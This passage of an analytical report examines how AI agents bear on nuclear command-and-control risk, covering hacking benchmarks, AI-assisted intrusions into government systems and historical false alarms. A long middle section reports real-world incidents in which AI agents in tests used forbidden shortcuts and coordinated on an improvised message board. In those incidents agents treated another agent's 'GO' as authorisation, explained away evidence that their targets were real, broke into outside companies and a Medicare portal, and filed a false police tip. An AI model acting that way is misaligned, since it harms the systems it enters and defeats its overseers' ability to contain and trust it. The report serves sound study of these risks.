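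Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so some of Mythos's improvement between April and May may have been luck.

Rule-breaking makes the scores harder to read. In separate AISI tests, all five models it examined sometimes used forbidden shortcuts instead of solving the task as intended. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate between 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A shortcut can inflate a score if the testers miss it. Still, a real attacker would be glad of one, so it isn't necessarily a sign of weak hacking skills. (Agents have also strayed out of test environments into real systems, which is a different problem.)

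The same tests can also understate the danger. AISI's time-horizon estimates assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. An intelligence service could pay for far more, make thousands of attempts, and have experts step in whenever an agent got stuck. A model that fails on a range might succeed with that kind of help. Range results are therefore useful for comparing models and for showing that agents can now link many steps together, but they are a poor guide to the chance of success against any particular network, especially one built differently from the range.

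### Attacks on governments in late 2026

Agents have since faced real defences much more often. In July 2026, a Chinese engineer publicly released Artex, an AI tool meant to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it for attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) groups Artex with similar tools such as Cairn. These tools let a user set a goal in plain language and leave agents to carry out much of the attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

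CISA would not say how many federal agencies the AI attacks had affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. On 5 December the FBI said that hackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against government, law enforcement and other targets since at least October. The FBI did not name the agencies or the culprits, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

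*NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, Defense One, 2026) states as fact that AI was used in recent penetrations of American and Canadian systems. Officials have been more cautious about individual cases. Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, said the activity in government networks "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools (ABC News, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline*, 2026). The breach she described involved an online system for export permits. Ministers later confirmed that the attackers had stolen data, and SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) reports that about 125,000 documents were affected.

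The most sensitive American case involved a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public and commercially available information. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by The Straits Times, cites unnamed people who believed that the hackers had used the AI tool Artex. They said the breach had not put classified material at risk. Investigators did not yet know who was responsible. Ten days later, officials told the Times they were "quite confident" that the hackers had links to China, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), which also covers a breach of the FBI's national crime database.

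None of these confirmed cases involved a nuclear warning or command network. CISA's category of federal civilian agencies excludes the Pentagon. Greig lists the Defense Department among agencies that recently disclosed breaches, but the list covers cyber incidents whether or not they involved AI. The spy agencies' system is more relevant because analysts can combine its data with other intelligence, and leaders use intelligence to interpret an ambiguous warning. But the published accounts describe stolen or exposed information and give no sign that anyone altered it.

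These attacks do show that agents can succeed quickly against organisations with working security teams. Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. The methods were mostly familiar. CISA stresses that the new tools exploit the same kinds of weakness as before, but in more organisations at once.

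The Defense Science Board sorts attackers into tiers by capability. AI tools have clearly made the lowest tier, attackers who exploit known flaws, larger and faster. There are signs that the tools also reach the middle of the scale. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers who breached Asian universities had apparently used an AI tool called Cairn to find a flaw unknown to the software's maker. No published evidence shows an agent working alone at the level of the top tiers, and the board thought a covert attack on the best-protected systems would require that level of capability.

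### From ordinary networks to nuclear ones

The most obvious obstacle is an air gap, meaning the network has no outside connection. The agents in the 2025 campaign ran on Anthropic's servers and constantly exchanged messages with their targets, which an air gap prevents.

Unfamiliar equipment is another obstacle. Models learn largely from public text and code, which contain a lot about common office software and presumably very little about old military equipment with secret manuals. Attackers can buy a commercial program and practise on it, but they can't buy a missile-warning centre's systems. An agent might now greatly speed up some of the custom engineering that Lindsay thought necessary, but it would still need prior intelligence about the target.

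Attackers who use the new AI tools give up stealth for speed, according to Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. That suits a criminal who wants to rob many companies before anyone reacts, but not a spy who needs to stay hidden in a single network for months. However, in the Pentagon tests that GAO reviewed, some operators of military systems did not notice even a noisy intruder.

Additional barriers can sharply reduce an agent's chance of completing an intrusion. Suppose the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally difficult and independent. An agent that completed all of them in 30% of attempts would have about a 96% chance of success at each step. If a better-protected network required twice as many steps of the same difficulty, the agent's chance of finishing would fall to 9%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a single step that the agent cannot manage reduces the chance to zero.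 Conversely, a small improvement at each step greatly increases the chance of completing a long series, which may be part of the reason range scores have risen so suddenly.

These obstacles best protect the most isolated systems, but much of what a launch decision depends on is less isolated, including suppliers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Google had found hackers using an AI tool in an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. The published account does not connect the intrusion with nuclear work, but companies in that sector build missiles and satellites, and their office networks resemble those where agents already succeed.

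Intruders could also get in through maintenance links, since even isolated equipment needs repairs, new parts and software updates from outside. Insiders have legitimate access and can make mistakes or be deceived, and Google found hackers using AI to impersonate recruiters. Another route is through the connected support networks for planning, logistics, personnel and intelligence. Breaching one of these networks might reveal useful information or corrupt the advice that leaders receive, but it does not give an intruder control of a warning sensor or an order.

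The published results therefore carry over well to many launch-adjacent systems and poorly to the isolated core of NC3. The difference may shrink as the United States replaces fixed links with a network based on the internet protocol, because agents have far more experience with that technology. Agents mainly supply skilled labour, so against isolated networks they may help a major intelligence service more than a criminal group. The intelligence service may already have secret manuals and a way into the network, and lack only the people to exploit them. Criminal groups have never had either, and agents do not provide them.

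### AI and the security of military messages

An attacker who could break the encryption protecting a message might not need to break into a network. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, has warned that advances in AI could threaten the internet's current encryption standards. Skinner reports that major technology companies responded by urging organisations to adopt stronger protections sooner.

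Despite that warning, a forger would still have to defeat the particular method that authenticates a launch order, and the public does not know all the methods the American military uses. Launch crews check messages against codes kept in a locked safe, and breaking the encryption used on the internet would not by itself reveal those codes. Suppliers and support networks are at greater risk because many of them rely on the same commercial encryption as everyone else. Military equipment also stays in service for decades. If AI finds weaknesses in established encryption methods, a system that takes ten years to change its encryption will be in more danger than one that can change it in a month.

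### Attackers, defenders and slow repairs

AI also helps defenders. NATO uses OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and the people who maintain the software have confirmed 95% of the AI-flagged problems they have assessed so far, according to Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*. That rate is impressive, but it excludes the problems nobody has assessed yet. Defenders also have some advantages, since they can examine their own code before anyone attacks it and one repair can protect every user of a program. AI may also help them prove that some programs are free of certain kinds of flaw.

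However, attackers can move sooner because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find it, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it everywhere. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a NATO official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, as saying that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack could once be years, but might now be hours or even minutes. It adds that NATO's yearly spending on cyber defence has grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

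Events in autumn 2026 suggest that attackers have the advantage for now. Firms that help hacking victims told Reuters in late November that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, Greig reports. This evidence is rough because the figures cover breaches of all kinds, and some victims may have looked harder for intruders after the recent publicity. In the longer run, defenders could catch up if AI finds and repairs flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

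That is less likely to help where repairs are slow, as GAO found they were in at least one weapon programme. CISA advises civilian agencies to install security updates promptly and to consider disconnecting equipment they cannot repair at once. The Canadian government warned that it might take public websites offline while it made repairs. A missile-warning network, by contrast, has to work around the clock, and its engineers must be sure that an update will not produce a false alarm or a blank screen. Hurried repairs are also risky. The US director of national intelligence blamed a November outage at the National Security Agency on an effort to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

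A tool that finds a thousand flaws in a military system is of limited use to a defender who can fix only twenty a year, while an attacker with a similar tool could exploit any that remain. For now, keeping nuclear systems isolated makes up for much of this disadvantage, because a flaw is harmless until an intruder can reach it. If the Pentagon connects more parts of its nuclear command system to each other, it will have to fix flaws there much faster than it usually has in its weapons.

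## Have AI agents entered systems that nobody told them to enter?

In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which an agent working on a test or research task broke into a real organisation's computers although nobody had told it to. In the hacking campaigns of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, people chose the targets or at least set the goal. As far as the public record shows, none of the agents in the disclosed cases entered a nuclear or missile-warning system. The cases are still relevant to nuclear risk because they show how agents behave when a task leads them beyond what they are allowed to do, and how long people can take to find out.

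### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case began as a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 capture-the-flag tasks, each with a hidden "flag" to retrieve. OpenAI lowered the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Signs of trouble had appeared weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board where agents could leave notes for one another. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they decided the evaluation then under way did not need to stop. On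 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board.

By 8 July, agents in the ExploitGym test had set up a new board. Two days later they got into accounts at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, and on 11 July began a much larger intrusion. Hugging Face later counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They also got into accounts on four other services. From 13 to 19 July they broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring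 tool.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. The company announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). It had already contacted the FBI. Many experts assumed a foreign government was probing defences (Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, said afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

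OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, and told the public the next day. The company learned that its own agents were responsible nine days after the main intrusion began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it was not running on this test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company already knew about this incident when it improved its monitors.

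### What the agents were after

Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had used the message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Most had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. Many had already obtained the flag by cheating but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) at first described them as stealing the answers to the test.

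OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score their test, and the break-in did not improve their scores. Nobody watching from Hugging Face's side could have guessed this.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised they were out of bounds. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped took this as authorisation, although the second agent had no authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

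Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training or the later break-in at OpenAI. They had far more material than three people could read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are best read as estimates.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Weeks before the Hugging Face incident, another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system. This one had been asked to research medical spending, not to hack anything, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public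 and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs. Almost a month later, on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, uses to receive security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

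### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents it found, and the company added a fourth on 9 September. In each case, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag task from the same outside supplier. The instructions said the network was a simulation with no internet connection, but the supplier's test machines were connected to the internet.

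Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but continued, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the code within about an hour, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company, concluded that its target was real, and stopped. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to find a way to abandon its task.

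Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the code there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then abandoned that conclusion, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged.

Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown the same computer output without the preceding history were much more likely to read it as real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so less accurately when an honest answer would have ended its task.

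The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model, Mythos 5, and deliberately gave it internet access, as was its usual practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. OpenAI (2026) also reported that two outside testers had seen its models go beyond the intended limits. Meta has said that one of its models hacked a real system during testing, and Google has confirmed that its models did so too. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies.

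In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data, and submitted forms they should have left alone. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies and the White House.

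One of those forms went to a police department. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information about a homicide and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The Philadelphia police marked the tip as spam, according to Fortune. The tip did no harm, but it was a false report to a government body, and no person had decided to send it.

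### Days to months

The people affected learned about these intrusions slowly, and usually from the company whose agent was responsible.

| Incident | Intrusion began | Developer found it | Victim told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| First three Claude cases (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
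| Fourth Claude case (Anthropic) | January | August or September | By 9 September |

Hugging Face was unusual in detecting the intruder itself. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed nothing. When Hugging Face investigated, the American AI models it tried to use refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish this work from an attack, so it used a Chinese model instead.

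Nobody was hurrying in most of these cases, and a company might answer faster if a government urgently asked whether an intruder was its agent. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, but that search of about 141,000 test runs missed a set of records containing the fourth. In a crisis, a quick "yes, that was ours" would probably be reliable and would deserve much more trust than a quick "no". But even a "yes" might take a day, far longer than a president would have after a warning of attack.

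The companies' explanations also changed. OpenAI's first explanation was about stolen answers, and its later one was about the scorer. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). By September it had withdrawn that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

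### Faulty tests or misbehaving agents?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story", which is close to Anthropic's original view. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Most of the serious cases came from tests in which people had instructed a model to hack something and had removed the safeguards that customers' versions carry. When OpenAI restored the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The harm was also limited. Anthropic's second search, through about 481 million records, found no further cases as serious as the four.

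The opposing view is that better containment would have hidden the problem without removing it. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", and lists both misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards as causes. It found that agents had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during one model's training, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Anthropic now thinks its models interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing, and that they pursue tasks recklessly.

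Poor containment explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why they kept going after signs that they should stop. It fits the Medicare case especially poorly, since that agent had a research task and nobody had told it to attack anything. It also fits the British tests poorly, because the internet connection was intentional and about a fifth of the runs went wrong. But none of the companies has reported an agent with a hostile aim of its own, and the agents were trying to complete the tasks people had given them.

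Newer models seem to behave better, at least in simulation. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. But the later models took that action only after correctly stating that the scene was a simulation, so the result is a weak guide to how they would behave in a real network.

The reassurance about safeguards applies mainly to ordinary customers. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but an intelligence service using an agent for espionage would be giving it that instruction. The service would also have to remove or avoid any safeguard that made the agent refuse, so the agent would be working under conditions much like those of the tests.

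### The bearing on nuclear systems

Anthropic has not named the American agencies in its October report, but it describes the cases as involving websites, and nothing published suggests a link to nuclear forces. All the known intrusions took place over the internet or inside networks connected to it, so, like the test scores, they are more relevant to launch-adjacent systems than to the isolated core of NC3.

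An AI agent could end up in a launch-adjacent system while working on a task unrelated to nuclear weapons. The agents in the 2026 cases were trying to get a test score or figures on medical spending. An agent given a similarly routine task by a military planner or a spy agency might enter a rival's logistics network to complete it, and its operators might find out later than anyone else.

Mistaking a real system for an exercise is a particular worry because armed forces also rehearse on simulated networks. An agent that had practised on one might treat a real military system as another exercise and explain away signs that it was real. Anthropic's unreleased model eventually noticed its mistake and withdrew, but when the company reran that episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

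## Could an intruder make a state believe it is under attack?

No government has publicly reported a spoofed warning in a military early-warning system. The best evidence about how officers would handle one comes from accidental false alarms. At least four times between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet or Russian officers had to work out within minutes whether a warning was real.

### Four false alarms

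On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD indicated that the Soviet Union had launched a large missile attack, and NORAD immediately told other command posts. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any incoming missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

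A technician had mistakenly put a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack into a NORAD computer. The screens showed a realistic attack, with no sign that it was simulated. Staff at the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected nothing. Some officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm at the time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, said that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency in handling them.

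PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that on 3 June 1980, missile crews again received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft. This time the displays made little sense. They showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*, and different command posts saw different numbers. The sensors had detected no attack. Doubt seems to have lasted minutes rather than hours, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, notes that accounts of the episode differ.

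A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused the false warnings. GAO told Congress in 1985 that lax testing had contributed to them, that the repairs had cost more than $16 million, and that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". An earlier GAO audit, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, attributed the system's shortcomings to poor management and inadequate computers. The Air Force had started to upgrade those computers in 1968 and did not expect the new ones to be ready until November 1981.

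After one of these warnings, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report a Soviet attack. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it in June 1980, with 2,200 missiles reportedly on the way.

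On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were much worse than in 1979, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite control centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought it unlikely that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Gizmodo also quotes him as saying he had a "funny feeling" in his gut.

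Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. He relaxed after some 23 minutes, when ground radars had detected nothing and no missile had landed. His job was to judge the warning and pass it on. He never had the authority to decide on a counterattack, though Gizmodo credits him with deciding not to launch one. If he had reported a real attack, his superiors might also have waited for the radars, but nobody can know what they would have done.

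On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected the rocket, which resembled a missile from an American submarine. The warning went to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After several minutes, the operators saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Some specialists think that popular accounts exaggerate how close Russia came to a decision.

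These errors arose at different points in the warning systems. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked properly but the computers showed a false attack, so officers could correct the error by checking what the sensors had detected. In 1983, the satellites themselves gave a false warning, and the officer on duty had to rely on his own judgement until radar evidence was available. In 1995, the radar correctly detected a rocket, but its operators had not received the notice that would have explained the launch.

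None of these errors was designed to deceive. The jumbled numbers in 1980 were easy to doubt, but a forger would presumably try to make a warning consistent. The 1979 tape is the closest of the four to a deliberate deception, because its makers meant it to look like an attack. Officers still rejected it within minutes by checking it against the sensors.

### False alerts to the public

Hackers have repeatedly sent false warnings of attack to civilians. In February 2023, commercial radio stations in several Russian regions told listeners to take shelter from a missile strike. The following month, broadcasters in Moscow carried a false air-raid alert that advised people to take iodine tablets, which offer some protection against radioactive fallout. Russia's emergencies ministry blamed hackers both times. That June, stations near the Ukrainian border broadcast an AI-generated imitation of President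 Vladimir Putin declaring martial law and a general mobilisation.

In June 2022, sirens sounded in Jerusalem and Eilat for almost an hour although nobody had fired a rocket. Israel's cyber directorate suspected that hackers had got into municipal loudspeakers, and said the army's own alert system was not the source. In October 2023, shortly after Hamas attacked Israel, hackers sent false alerts, including one about an incoming nuclear bomb, through a privately made phone app that relays rocket warnings.

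Public alert systems are much easier targets than military warning systems. They are meant to reach as many people as possible at once, so they send alerts over the internet, commercial broadcasts and phone networks. Some are run by small organisations with few security staff. People who receive an alert have no sensor data to compare it with, and the sensible response is to take shelter before checking whether it is real. A missile-warning centre, by contrast, sends its reports over restricted networks to a small number of trained officers, who are supposed to question them and can contact the sensor sites.

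Hawaii's false alert of 13 January 2018 shows how separate public alerts are from military warning. An employee of the state's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a ballistic missile warning to phones across the islands. No hacking was involved. The military's regional command confirmed within a few minutes that there was no missile, but many residents still expected to die, and state officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

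A false public alert could still affect a nuclear crisis indirectly. A rival government that saw a whole city going into shelters might wonder whether the country's leaders were about to start a war and expected retaliation. Those leaders might also have to calm a frightened public when they needed to concentrate on the military situation.

### Where false information could enter

In its 1980 report on the false alerts, the U.S. Senate listed the parts of the American warning system as sensors, computers and communication links, and command posts. Leaders also draw on intelligence reports and open sources, such as news and social media. False information could enter at any of these points, but the existing checks would catch it more reliably at some than at others.

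**Sensor data** are subject to the strongest check, dual phenomenology (confirmation by two different kinds of sensor). This check eventually exposed the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Its weakness is that officers may have only the satellite's report while they wait for radar data.

**Processing and displays** are different because an error there can appear on many screens at once. In 1979 the training data went to the main American warning centres, a routing that Wright (2016) calls inexplicable in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*. Having two kinds of sensor helps little if officers see the data from both only through the faulty computer. Officers resolved the 1979 alarm because they could contact the radar sites directly. A more automated system might make such contact easier or leave nobody at the sites to ask, depending on its design.

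**Intelligence reports** depend much more on human assessment. Radar can detect a missile in flight, but not a foreign leader's decision to launch one. Analysts compare reports and check how each source got its information, which can take days. A forged report could make leaders more willing to believe an ambiguous warning, though it would not make missiles appear on a warning screen.

Open sources are the easiest to falsify, since anyone can publish. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which an Israeli minister threatened a nuclear attack on Pakistan, and he publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the exchange went no further. Fooling Asif did not require AI, but AI now lets people produce convincing text, pictures and video in enormous quantities.

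Lin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026) lists outright falsehoods, true but misleading information, provocative content and distractions among the dangers. The article describes three hypothetical scenarios in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence or confusing the signals that nuclear powers send each other, according to its publisher, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). An extract in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) adds fabricated eyewitness accounts and manipulated satellite data. In the extract, Lin argues that synthetic content often influences early assessments more than traditional intelligence does.

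That last claim is hard to test. Fakes spread quickly in a crisis, but a government with its own satellites and intelligence agencies can check them in ways the public can't. But the checks may come too late if a leader has already responded in public, as Asif did. Smaller nuclear powers with fewer sensors of their own may also have to rely more on commercial images and news reports.

Political context can expose a false warning at any of these points, because officers will ask why an enemy would attack now. It helped in 1979, when there was no obvious reason for war. In a severe crisis, however, context can make a false warning more convincing. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a clash with Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who expected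 an attack, reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. Data falsified by an intruder at such a moment would be easier to believe because it would match what the crew already expected.

### Checks that share a weakness

Several checks are much better than one only if they fail independently. As an invented example, suppose that each of two sensors gives a false indication of attack on one day in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days. Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause that always affects both, such as a flaw in common software. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Joint errors then occur on about 11 days in a million, so even this small overlap makes them about 11 times as common.

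The calculation also assumes that errors happen by chance, but an intruder would cause them deliberately and may choose a moment when people are tired, frightened or already expecting an attack. A long record of the two sensors never being wrong together is therefore good evidence that they are unlikely to both be wrong by accident, but weaker evidence that an intruder is unlikely to deceive the people relying on them.

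Intelligence agencies face the same problem with human sources. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Much of the evidence came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His claims appeared in so many documents that they looked well supported. If several analysts put the same question to the same AI model, their agreement might likewise rest on a single source.

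Separate sensors and software would avoid some of this, but no warning system can be separate from everything. Lin (2025) points out in the conference slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons* that NC3 has never been completely isolated from the rest of the world. The leaders it serves also get information elsewhere, so false information could reach the people who interpret the warning network's output even if nobody entered the network.

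### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, false information from an AI tool spread through part of the American military and almost led to an armed operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. No intruder was involved; an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

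The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the report's familiar format seems to have made the conclusion look as if it came from ordinary analysis.

American forces prepared to intercept the vessel, with an armed party getting ready to board and military aircraft already in the air. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the planned operation. They discovered that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

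The account comes from four anonymous people. One said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The first claim fits what officials reportedly found, but the second is a guess about how China would have responded to the boarding. The US command responsible for the Middle East did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

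Human review stopped the operation, but only after people had read the report, believed it and sent aircraft without checking the underlying evidence. Each reader may have assumed that someone else had already checked it. AI had produced the error, and its rewriting made this assumption more likely by removing flaws that might have prompted a question. An intruder who altered the underlying intelligence, or the tool that summarised it, might benefit from the same trust.

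The case is a poor model for a missile warning in other ways. A ship moves slowly, so officials could postpone the boarding with little harm while they checked. Missile-warning staff may have only 20 minutes before warheads land. However, they have better instruments for checking a claim. The officials had no second sensor to consult, because no radar can identify what is inside a crate.

The incident also reflects how quickly the American military has adopted AI. In January 2026, the Pentagon announced a strategy to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of its three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification (The Jerusalem Post, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*). Different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures, and CNN found no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. At a hearing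 in Washington two days before CNN's story appeared, critics warned that AI might now select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Overloaded decision-makers

The ship case depended on a false report. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even when its information is accurate. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk. He and Lin think AI could overwhelm leaders, who already struggle to grasp what a nuclear war would mean, with more warnings, images and interpretations than they can absorb.

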